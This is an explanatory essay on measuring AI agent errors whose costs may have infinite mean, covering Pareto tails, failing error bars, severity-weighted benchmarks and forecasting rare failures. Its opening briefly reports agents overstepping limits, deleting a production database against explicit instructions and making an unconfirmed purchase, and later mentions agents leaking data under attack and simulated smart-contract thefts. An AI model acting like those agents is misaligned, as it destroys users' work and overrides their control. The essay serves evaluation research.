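# Evaluating AI systems when the costs of their errors may have no finite mean

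## What it means for a cost to have no finite mean

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software, for example by editing files, querying databases, sending messages or making purchases for a user. Most of its mistakes cost little, perhaps a few minutes for somebody to notice the problem and redo the step, but occasionally one costs a great deal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without its user's confirmation. Tom's Hardware, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, described an agent that wiped months of editing work from a production server.

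Anyone deciding whether to deploy such an agent would naturally want to know the average cost of its errors, but some kinds of loss have no finite average. Each loss is finite, but the rare large ones contribute so much that the theoretical average grows without limit as one counts more of them. Statisticians call this an infinite-mean distribution. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews published examples from earthquake damage, banking and cyber risk. It is an open question whether the costs of AI errors also have no finite mean.

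### Frequency and severity

The total cost of an agent's errors depends on their frequency (incidents per task or per year) and their severity (the cost of a single incident, in money or another stated unit of harm). Rabanser and colleagues score the two separately. Their compliance score is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no constraint. Their harm score covers only the tasks with a violation, and weights each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for low, medium or high severity. They multiply the violation rate by the average weight to get a risk figure. They leave this figure out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other measures could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Because the severity weights stop at 1.0, their mean is always finite, even though the mean cost in dollars may not be.

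The two quantities also call for different remedies. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, compares an ordinary plane crash, which kills between 100 and 400 people, with an imaginary one that kills everybody who has ever flown. Safety engineers manage ordinary crashes by making them rarer. With the imaginary kind, a low number of crashes gives little reassurance, so engineers would have to limit the damage a crash can do.

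### The mean as an area

Write X for the cost of one error and P(X > x) for its exceedance probability, the chance that the cost is greater than x. For any loss that cannot be negative, the mean is the area under the exceedance probability:

mean of X = ∫ P(X > x) dx, taken from x = 0 to infinity.

Suppose that 90% of an agent's errors cost $100, 9% cost $1,000 and 1% cost $50,000. The mean cost is $90 + $90 + $500 = $680. We can also calculate it by dividing the costs into layers. Every error costs at least $100, so the first layer contributes $100. One error in ten costs at least $1,000, so the next $900 contributes a tenth of that, or $90. One in a hundred costs $50,000, so the remaining $49,000 contributes a hundredth of that, or $490. These layers also add up to $680. Each is a rectangle under the curve of exceedance probability, so the mean is the area under that curve.

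Vila, Nakano and Castro (2026), in *Tail representations for absolute, signed-power, inverse, and logarithmic moments*, prove the identity without assuming that the mean is finite. The mean is therefore finite exactly when the area is finite.

The mean cost of an error is the area under the curve that gives the probability of the cost exceeding each amount. A probability never exceeds 1, so the area to the left of $10,000 is at most $10,000, and the same holds for any other amount. If the mean is infinite, the area to the right of every amount, however large, must therefore be infinite. An evaluator can use thousands of cheap errors to estimate what a typical error costs, but not to show that the mean is finite.

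The simplest distribution whose tail can hold an infinite area is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α, for x at or above θ.

Here θ is the smallest possible loss, and α is the tail index, the power at which the chance of a loss above x falls as x grows. Doubling the size of the loss always divides the chance by 2^α, whether the starting point is $2,000 or $2 billion. When α is greater than 1 the area works out as

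mean = θ + θ/(α − 1) = αθ/(α − 1).

When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. To see why, suppose the tail is divided into tenfold ranges, such as $1,000 to $10,000 and $10,000 to $100,000. Each range is ten times as wide as the one before it, while the exceedance probability is lower by a factor of 10^α, so the area under the exceedance curve is 10^(1 − α) times the area over the previous range. At α = 2, each range adds a tenth of what the last one added, and the total converges. At α = 1, each range adds the same amount, and at α = 0.8, each adds about 1.6 times as much as the last, so in both cases the total grows without limit.

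### Two agents with the same smallest loss

The table compares the means and quantiles of error costs for two hypothetical agents. Each error costs at least θ = $1,000, and the costs follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2 for one agent and α = 0.8 for the other. A quantile, called Value-at-Risk in finance, is the loss that a given share of cases exceeds. For a Pareto distribution, the loss exceeded with probability p is θ(1/p)^(1/α), and p = 1/2 gives the median.

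| Cost of one error | α = 2 | α = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | about $1,414 | about $2,380 |
| 99.9% quantile | about $31,600 | about $5.6 million |
| Chance of a cost above $1 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 250 |
| Area up to $1 million | $1,999 | about $15,900 |
| Area up to $1 billion | $2,000 | about $75,200 |
| Area up to $1 trillion | $2,000 | about $311,000 |
| Mean | $2,000 | infinite |

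The medians differ by less than a factor of two, so a typical error from each agent would look much the same, but the 99.9% quantiles differ by a factor of nearly 180. For the first agent, losses above $1 million add about a dollar to the mean, so an analyst can ignore them. For the second, the calculated mean depends almost entirely on the size above which the analyst leaves losses out.

The expected cost per task is the chance of an error multiplied by the mean severity, so if the mean severity is infinite, the expected cost is infinite at any error rate above zero. Suppose that developers improve the second agent so that it errs on one task in 10,000 instead of one in 100. The chance that a task costs more than $1 million falls a hundredfold, from about 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 2.5 million, and the chance of exceeding any other loss above $1,000 falls by the same factor. The expected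 cost per task is still infinite. (The same improvement in the first agent would cut its expected cost per task from $20 to 20 cents.) Expected cost is therefore the wrong number for comparing agents whose errors have infinite mean severity, because it is infinite for all of them, even though some can be better than others and making errors rarer still helps.

### Infinite variance, skewness and infinite losses

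The variance measures how far losses spread around their mean, and it can be infinite even when the mean is finite. Chen and Wang explain that the nth moment of a Pareto distribution (the mean of X^n) is infinite exactly when α is n or less. The mean is therefore infinite when α is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. The first agent in the table has a mean of $2,000 but infinite variance. Its sample average would eventually settle, though slowly, and the usual formula for the margin of error would not apply. When α is above 2, both the mean and the variance are finite, and losses with a power-law tail may vary only moderately. For example, one insurance model in *Robust distortion riskmetrics over Bregman–Wasserstein balls and their intersections* (2026) has a tail index of 10, with a mean of about 11.1 and a standard deviation of 4.1.

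A distribution can be extremely skewed and still have a finite mean. A lognormal variable, whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve, can have many small values and a few enormous ones, but its tail is lighter than any power law's and its mean is always finite. A lognormal distribution with the same median and 99.9% quantile as the second agent's, about $2,380 and $5.6 million, has a mean of about $56,000. Above the 99.9% quantile, the two distributions separate. One error in a million costs more than about $370 million under the lognormal and about $32 billion under the Pareto. An evaluator with a few hundred incidents would have little data from that range.

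The term "heavy-tailed" is often used both for costs with a finite mean and for costs without one. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) lists the lognormal, which always has a finite mean, beside the Pareto, which may not, as prominent heavy-tailed distributions. It notes that actuaries use the lognormal for motor claims and the Pareto for fire claims. A report that AI incident costs are heavy-tailed therefore leaves open whether their mean is finite. So does a report that the costs span a very wide range. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman gives the example of North American bird species, whose abundances span more than five orders of magnitude and are probably lognormal.

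A cost can have an infinite mean even if every possible loss is finite. The standard illustration is the St. Petersburg lottery, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and receives 2^n dollars if that takes n tosses. The chance of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2^n, so each possible length of game adds one dollar to the expected payment. Because there is no limit to the possible lengths, the expected payment is infinite, although every actual payment is finite. Chen and Wang give an even simpler example, the reciprocal of a number chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, which follows a Pareto distribution with θ = 1 and α = 1 and also has an infinite mean. Any actual record of losses likewise has a finite average, but, as Newman explains, it may be a poor guide to the average of the next record.

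Real losses have an upper bound. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) gives the example of a firm, which can lose no more than its capitalization. The bound does not by itself solve the problem, because a very high bound has almost no visible effect on the data. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) also notes that the results of cutting off a tail vary greatly with the method.

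### Power laws in the tail only

Few real quantities follow a Pareto distribution from the smallest value upwards. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, observe that a power law more often holds only above some minimum. The general definition allows for this. A loss follows a power law with tail index α if

P(X > x) = L(x)/x^α,

where L varies slowly, meaning that L(tx)/L(x) approaches 1 for every fixed t > 0 as x grows. A constant varies slowly, and so does a logarithm. If α is below 1 the mean is infinite whatever L is. Exactly at 1 the factor L can tip the balance: a pure power law has an infinite mean there, but one whose tail also shrinks by the square of log x has a finite one. No estimate from data will ever be precise enough for this borderline to matter much.

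To model a tail without modelling the cheap errors as well, analysts usually turn to the generalized Pareto distribution. They pick a tail cut-off, the loss size above which they use the data to estimate the tail, and describe the amount by which a loss exceeds it:

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ), for x at or above 0.

The scale parameter β is in dollars, and the shape parameter ξ (xi) determines how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with ξ = 1/α, and the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−x/β), and when ξ is negative, the excess cannot exceed −β/ξ. A theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies using this family by showing that, for a large class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough level approximately follow it.

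For a pure Pareto distribution, the fit is exact. The first agent's costs in excess of $1,000 have ξ = 0.5 and β = $500. When ξ is below 1, the mean excess is β/(1 − ξ), which here is $1,000. Adding the first $1,000 gives the $2,000 in the table. The second agent has ξ = 1.25, so it has no finite mean excess.

### Two conventions for the exponent

Papers on power laws do not all report the same exponent. Many, including those by Newman and by Clauset and colleagues, report the exponent of the probability density, which gives the relative likelihood of losses close to x. The density is the rate at which the exceedance probability falls as x grows. Differentiating x^(−α) gives a multiple of x^(−(α + 1)), so the density exponent is one more than the tail index α, although both papers use α for the density exponent.

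| Reported number | Infinite mean | Infinite variance | Value for the second agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tail index α | 1 or less | 2 or less | 0.8 |
| Density exponent α + 1 | 2 or less | 3 or less | 1.8 |
| Shape parameter ξ = 1/α | 1 or more | 0.5 or more | 1.25 |

Confusing the density exponent with the tail index can reverse the conclusion about whether the mean is finite. Newman estimates a density exponent of 1.80 for the intensity of 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured in battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries involved. The tail index is one less, 0.80, so the fitted distribution has no finite mean. Someone who mistook 1.80 for the tail index would conclude that the mean is finite. Clauset and colleagues also use the density exponent and put its typical value between 2 and 3, which corresponds to a tail index between 1 and 2 and therefore to a finite mean and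 an infinite variance.

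## What benchmark averages and cost-weighted scores can tell

Most AI benchmarks report a pass rate, the share of tasks that a system completes correctly. Each task counts as 0 or 1, so the results have a finite mean and variance however costly the failures would be, and an evaluator can put valid error bars around the pass rate. The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent results with finite variance is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed in simulations that these error bars are too narrow on small tests. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and when a model gets every question right the interval has zero width. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval,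 either of which takes a few lines of code. For a system that fails 2 tasks out of 100, the normal formula gives an interval for the error rate of −0.7% to 4.7%, while the Wilson interval is 0.6% to 7.0%.

A benchmark's pass rate is enough to measure how often a system fails. Problems arise when an evaluator weights each failure by its cost or uses the pass rate as a proxy for cost.

### Systems A and B

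Two hypothetical systems make errors whose costs follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000. System A errs on 2% of tasks, and its error costs have a tail index of 0.8. System B errs on 4% of tasks, and its error costs have a tail index of 1.5. In a test of 2,000 tasks each, A would make about 40 errors and B about 80. The 95% Wilson intervals for their error rates would be 1.5% to 2.7% for A and 3.2% to 5.0% for B, so the test would give strong evidence that A is more accurate.

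The chance that a single task costs more than x dollars is the error rate multiplied by the exceedance probability:

A: 0.02 × (1,000/x)^0.8

B: 0.04 × (1,000/x)^1.5

Dividing A's chance of causing a loss above x by B's gives 0.5 × (x/1,000)^0.7. The ratio is 1 when (x/1,000)^0.7 = 2, so the two curves cross at x = 1,000 × 2^(1/0.7), or about $2,700. A is less likely than B to cause a loss above x when x is below this point, and more likely when x is beyond it.

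| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 2% | 4% |
| Tail index | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Mean cost of an error | infinite | $3,000 |
| Chance per task of a loss above $10,000 | 0.32% | 0.13% |
| Chance per task of a loss above $1 million | 1 in 12,600 | 1 in 790,000 |
| Chance per task of a loss above $1 billion | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 25 billion |

On any given task, A is about 63 times as likely as B to cause a loss above $1 million, and about 7,900 times as likely to cause one above $1 billion. The 2,000-task test would probably not show this even if it recorded costs, because A would make no error costing more than $1 million in about 85% of such tests. Which system to deploy depends on how much the large losses matter, which the pass rate doesn't measure.

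### Why the average cost never settles

Recording the cost of each error and comparing averages works for B, whose average slowly approaches $3,000, but fails for A. We can see why by working out how large the total cost of n errors will be.

Among n errors, the expected number that cost more than x is n(θ/x)^α, where θ is the smallest possible cost. This number equals one at x = θn^(1/α), so that is the typical size of the largest of the n costs. For A, the typical largest cost is about $316,000 with 100 errors and $100 million with 10,000.

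Next, add up the costs below that level. When α is below 1, their expected total is

n ∫ x · αθ^α x^(−α−1) dx = (α/(1 − α)) · θ · (n^(1/α) − n),

taken from x = θ to x = θn^(1/α). For large n the second term hardly matters, so the smaller costs together come to about α/(1 − α) times the largest one. At α = 0.8 that is four times. The whole total is then about five times the largest cost, and it grows in proportion to n^(1/α), faster than n itself. Dividing by n gives the average, which grows roughly as

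n^(1/α − 1).

At α = 0.8, the exponent is 0.25, so a test set 10,000 times larger gives an average about ten times higher (10,000^0.25 = 10).

| Errors in the sample | A: typical largest cost | A: rough average | B: typical largest cost | B: rough average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $316,000 | $11,800 | $21,500 | $2,570 |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $46,000 | $464,000 | $2,910 |
| 1 million | $32 billion | $154,000 | $10 million | $2,980 |
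| 100 million | $10 trillion | $496,000 | $215 million | $2,996 |

The rough averages count costs up to the typical largest one, and the averages of real samples from A would vary widely around them. On small samples, the average grows somewhat faster than the formula suggests because the neglected term still matters. Going from 100 errors to a million multiplies the average by 13.

A's largest error typically makes up about a fifth of its total at every sample size, because the largest error grows as fast as the total does. B's largest error makes up less than 2% of its total after 10,000 errors, and about 0.3% after a million.

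The running average for A climbs in sudden jumps. Once it reaches $46,000, about 95% of further errors cost less than that and lower it. An evaluator who plots it would see long, gentle declines that look like convergence, and then a jump when one very expensive error arrives.

### Error bars, bootstraps and significance tests

A sample average approaches the true mean, by the law of large numbers, only if that mean is finite. Chen and Wang point out that when the mean of a loss is infinite, the sample average goes to infinity with probability 1. They add that this rules out Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an expected loss by averaging many simulated ones. Running a simulator longer on A's errors would only produce a larger estimate.

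Normal error bars fail too, but there is no sign of this in the calculation, because the sample's standard deviation divided by the square root of n can always be computed. For A, the largest cost dominates both the standard deviation and the average, so the error bar stays a roughly constant fraction of the average instead of shrinking. With 10,000 errors, an evaluator might report an average cost of $46,000, plus or minus $25,000. With 100 million errors, the evaluator might report $496,000, plus or minus $253,000. The larger sample gives a wider interval, and its average is far outside the earlier interval.

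B is a milder case, with a finite mean but infinite variance. The central limit theorem therefore does not apply, and the average, suitably rescaled, follows a skewed distribution called a stable law. The estimation error in B's average shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so making the estimate ten times more precise takes about 1,000 times as many observed errors instead of 100 times. The average also tends to fall below $3,000, since most samples lack the rare large costs that raise it.

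The bootstrap is a popular way to compute error bars without assuming a normal curve. An evaluator draws new samples of the same size from the recorded costs, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as an error bar. No resample can contain a cost larger than the largest one recorded, so the method cannot represent the losses that make A's mean infinite. The spread also depends heavily on that largest recorded cost. About 37% of resamples leave it out, another 37% include it once, and the rest include it twice or more. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were unreliable on small tests even for pass rates, which don't involve costs.

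Significance tests have the same weakness, because testing whether two means differ amounts to checking whether a confidence interval for their difference contains zero. When both systems have infinite mean costs, that difference is not even defined. Suppose an evaluator tests two identical copies of A on separate sets of tasks of the same size. In more than half of such comparisons, one copy's worst error will cost at least three times as much as the other's, and in about a quarter it will cost at least ten times as much. Once the tests are large, these proportions do not change with their size. One copy will often look much less costly than the other, and a larger test will not correct this.

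Evaluators can still make sound comparisons by recording only whether each task's cost exceeds a threshold. The share of tasks that cost more than $10,000 is a proportion, like a pass rate, so the Wilson interval applies whatever the tail looks like. In a test of 20,000 tasks, A would exceed $10,000 about 63 times and B about 25 times, which gives intervals of roughly 0.25% to 0.40% for A and 0.08% to 0.18% for B. That is good evidence that A exceeds $10,000 more often than B, but little evidence about losses above $1 billion. Chen and Wang similarly advise analysts who cannot rule out an infinite mean to prefer methods based on the ranking of losses to methods based on their averages.

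### Robust estimators and the Bahadur–Savage theorem

Some estimators of the mean cope with outliers much better than the plain average does. In one of the best known, median-of-means, an analyst divides the data at random into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. One enormous cost can then distort only one group's average. If the variance is finite, the method gives error bounds nearly as tight as those for normal data, even when the data are not normal.

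If the variance is infinite, median-of-means still works as long as the mean of X^(1+ε) is finite for some ε above zero. For ε up to 1, the error shrinks as n^(−ε/(1+ε)). B's costs have finite moments of every order below 1.5, so ε can be anything under 0.5, and the rate comes close to n^(−1/3). The method makes very bad estimates of B's mean less likely, but it does not make the mean much faster to learn.

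A's costs do not even have a finite mean, so the median-of-means guarantee does not apply. The method would still give a fairly stable number, but that number would depend on the group size. With 10,000 errors, ten groups of 1,000 give a result about twice as high as a hundred groups of 100, because the averages grow with group size. An evaluator could therefore halve the reported cost by choosing the smaller groups. Dropping the largest few percent of costs also gives a stable figure, but it is a good estimate only of the average cost of the remaining errors.

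All these guarantees assume something about the tail. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that such an assumption is necessary, even when the mean is known to be finite. For costs, their theorem implies that any upper limit on the mean that holds with 95% confidence for every finite-mean distribution must be infinite, and therefore useless, at least 95% of the time.

Consider any system whose errors cost $2,000 on average, and a second system that is identical except that one error in a million costs $1 trillion. The second system's mean cost per error is about $1 million higher. Yet 99% of samples of 10,000 errors from it contain no trillion-dollar error, so they look exactly like samples from the first system. A procedure that gives the second system a valid upper limit on its mean cost 95% of the time must therefore give the first system a limit above $1 million at least 94% of the time.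 Making the extra error rarer but sufficiently more expensive raises the required limit without bound and makes the two systems even harder to tell apart.

To get a finite upper limit, an evaluator has to rule out the trillion-dollar error on other grounds, such as a known maximum cost, a known bound on the variance, or an assumed shape for the tail. So when a report gives an expected cost per task with an upper confidence limit, readers can reasonably ask which assumption produced the limit. The theorem doesn't apply to pass rates, because no task can count for more than 1.

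### How current benchmarks weight errors

Recent benchmarks that weight errors mostly use a few levels of severity. The reliability benchmark of Rabanser and colleagues gives its worst violations four times the weight of its mildest. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists, and gives increasing weights to mild, moderate and severe errors. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an AI agent under attack by the worst action it took. One defence scored as stopping every attack on the usual yes-or-no measure, but the agent still leaked information. A panel of AI judges mostly agreed with the paper's rule-based grades, but tended to miss level 6, which is reserved for chains of actions that grow worse step by step.

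Scores on scales like these always have a finite mean, so ordinary statistics apply to them, but every error in the top level counts the same, however large it is. Suppose an evaluator rates A's and B's errors as low severity up to $10,000, medium up to $100,000 and high above that. With the weights of Rabanser and colleagues, A's risk figure is 0.006 per task and B's is 0.010, so A looks clearly safer. With steeper weights, say 1 for low, 8 for medium and 24 for high, the two systems are almost equal, at 0.0502 for A and 0.0495 for B. In dollars, B's expected cost per task is $120 and A's is infinite. The ranking depends on the weights, and no finite set of weights reflects the difference in the tails above $100,000.

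Severity levels are more informative when evaluators report how often each one occurs. Wu and colleagues also report these frequencies. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases carried potential for severe harm, compared with 37% if the doctor did nothing. Because these percentages count cases without weighting them by cost, they remain valid however costly the worst cases are.

A finer scale can describe the shape of the tail within its range. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) scored the answers of 21 open-weight language models to 10,000 factual questions in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). Wang then used a measure from seismology, the slope b at which the logarithm of the number of errors falls as severity rises. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of questions, but their slopes were 0.66 and 1.12, so severe errors were relatively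 more common for DeepSeek. Wang found similar error rates but clearly different slopes in 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models using human-consensus scores, and in 31 using scores from AI judges alone.

The comparison is weaker at the severe end. In the fits to the AI judges' scores, DeepSeek's slope came from all of its 5,548 errors, and Ministral's from only the 231 that scored 2.5 or more, so the two slopes describe different parts of the scale. When Wang used a cut-off of 3.0 for every model, only two pairs of models still differed clearly. He notes that a scale ending at 4 cannot support claims about how a tail behaves as severity increases without limit. He uses "heavy-tailed" to mean only that, within the scale, errors become less frequent more slowly than exponentially as severity increases.

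Even a precise slope would not show whether the mean cost is finite, because that depends on how severity scores translate into money. If each extra point multiplies the cost by ten, b is also the tail index in dollars, and the mean would be infinite if a slope of 0.66 continued beyond the top of the scale. If each point multiplies the cost by three, the same slope gives a tail index of b/log₁₀(3), or about 1.4, and the mean would be finite. The scale measures how wrong an answer is, so a complete fabrication about a trivial matter may score high and cost nothing.

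*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) tried to estimate the consequences of errors directly. It showed AI judges four questions at a time and asked which wrong answer would do the most harm and which the least. A statistical model combined these choices into a cost for each of 15,000 questions, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1 point and the median error loses 2. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, yet Gemini had the higher utility score, 0.82 against 0.73. Part of the gap has little to do with the tail of the cost distribution, because half of the questions called for a refusal, and Gemini refused 92% of those, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

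The estimated costs run from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.1, and the worst error costs about 52 times the median. Among 15,000 errors, the largest would typically cost about 70,000 times the median with A's tail and about 380 times with B's. The narrow range on UtilityBench is weak evidence that real costs are equally narrow, because Lei and colleagues estimated it from judges' choices, which show how consistently the judges rank one error above another. If every judge agrees that a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong film title, their choices look the same whether it is a hundred or a million times worse. A check against 25 human annotators found a rank correlation of 0.71, which supports the order of the costs but not their size.

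Benchmarks that count money directly come closest to showing how much a few extreme values can affect a total. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects real thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer funds on a blockchain. Its figures are attackers' profits, which do not directly measure the cost of AI errors. Among the 539 thefts with a known profit, the median was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. One theft of $513 million made up nearly half of the $1.1 billion total, so leaving it out would cut the mean by almost half.

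Huang and colleagues asked AI agents to reproduce 200 of the thefts in a simulation and scored them in two ways. For each case, they divided the agent's profit by the real attacker's and limited the result to between 0 and 1, so that a small theft counts as much as a large one. They also added up the simulated dollars. OpenAI's Codex agent averaged 0.44 with GPT-5.5 and 0.43 with GPT-5.4, but took $57.4 million with the first and $25.3 million with the second. An agent running GLM-5.1 averaged only 0.25 but took $35.0 million, more than Codex with GPT-5.4. The limited score has a finite mean and supports ordinary error bars. The dollar total accurately describes these 200 cases, but a few large thefts can decide the ranking, and another 200 cases might reverse it. The same caution applies to SCONE-bench, in which Anthropic measures agents by the total value of the funds they steal in simulation.

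Insurers need an expected cost in dollars to set a price, so they have to make their assumption about the tail explicit. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) estimate the insurable loss from a record of an agent's actions, the customer's assets and the terms of the contract. They calculate average severity in their synthetic data with the formula for the mean of a lognormal distribution, which is always finite. Their method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but they measured that error against an expected loss calculated with the same formula, so the test could not have detected an infinite mean. An expert audit accepted 295 of 300 labels on real agent records unchanged. Xu and colleagues say this supports the labels' validity but not the dollar amounts, which they based on scenarios drawn from public incidents because no record of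 settled claims exists.

Their contracts also limit what the insurer pays, so the insurer's expected payment is finite however heavy the tail, and the customer bears any loss above the limit. The expected payment can still be hard to estimate. Their theorem on how much data accurate pricing requires assumes that no loss exceeds a bound B, and the required number of agent records grows with the fourth power of B. If everything else in the formula stays the same, a limit ten times higher requires 10,000 times as many records.

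## Estimating how often rare failures will occur in deployment

An evaluator can use ordinary statistics to estimate how often failures occur, however heavy the tail of their costs, as long as the failures are common enough to appear in a test. Many failures are too rare for that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that answer billions a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure triggered by one prompt in 100 million. An evaluation of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

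The simplest forecast of the number of failures multiplies the number of queries by the chance of failure per query. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula as a first approximation because the formula assumes independent queries under fixed conditions. The result also depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper repeats the calculation with strict, medium and broad definitions. The harder problem is estimating the chance of failure per query when the test contained no failures.

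### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n independent test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, about 2.996, rounded up. This is the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced.

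| Tasks without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per day at that limit, with a million tasks a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

In the previous section, system A causes a loss above $1 million on one task in 12,600, and system B on one in 790,000. If neither causes such a loss in 2,000 test tasks, the rule gives both the same upper limit of about one in 667, so the test wouldn't distinguish them. Ruling out a rate as high as A's would take about 38,000 tasks without such a loss, and ruling out one as high as B's would take about 2.4 million.

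Even these numbers hold only if the test tasks resemble deployment tasks, the test tasks are independent, and somebody notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If an automated judge catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. Testing on 2,000 tasks built from 50 templates may provide far less information than testing on 2,000 independent tasks.

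Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should shift belief from a given harm rate towards half that rate. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, then for any rate below about one in 72,000, a clean result favours half that rate by less than two to one.

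Kaur also points to a kind of evidence that requires less testing. If a testing procedure flags an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one clean run is nine times as likely with the safe model. But this only helps testers tell which kind of model they have, not how often ordinary users will run into the failure.

### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

Jones and colleagues learn more from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour being tested for. A query that elicits the behaviour once in 10,000 responses will almost certainly look harmless in an ordinary test, which samples one response, but its elicitation probability shows that it is riskier than one that does so once in a billion.

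Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k),

where c and k are positive constants. Taking logarithms again gives

−log(−log Q(n)) = k log n − log c,

which is a straight line in log n. They fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation set and extend it to larger n. Their justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also supplies the generalized Pareto distribution. In its terms, they assume that the transformed score −log(−log p) has an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0.

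For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds. The next values are 2.67 and 1.78. The forecast is therefore that one query in 10,000 will exceed about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. (Jones and colleagues call this relationship a power law, but it relates probabilities to numbers of queries and has no bearing on whether costs have a finite mean.)

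They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by calculating the probability of one specific harmful answer. They had 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and compared the forecasts with the results on much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a normal curve to the transformed scores of all the evaluation queries, which amounts to assuming that −log p is lognormal. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten.

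| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest | Lognormal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one response per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline did worst on the share of queries, where it was wrong by a factor of about 5,000 on average. A curve that fits the bulk of the data can be badly wrong in the tail. The same problem arises when estimating the tail index of costs.

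An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by a factor of far more than 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here, but an average of absolute errors counts them the same as overestimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalize underestimates more heavily and stays finite when an estimate is exactly zero.

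The last row of the table matters because a deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. They looked at cases where no evaluation query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but some query in the larger set did. Their forecasts correctly exceeded 0.5 in 75% of these cases.

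All of these tests extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 evaluation queries to a billion in deployment is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution, but real users may ask different things, and attackers adapt.

### When the evaluation set lacks a kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast can fail even when both sets come from the same distribution. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

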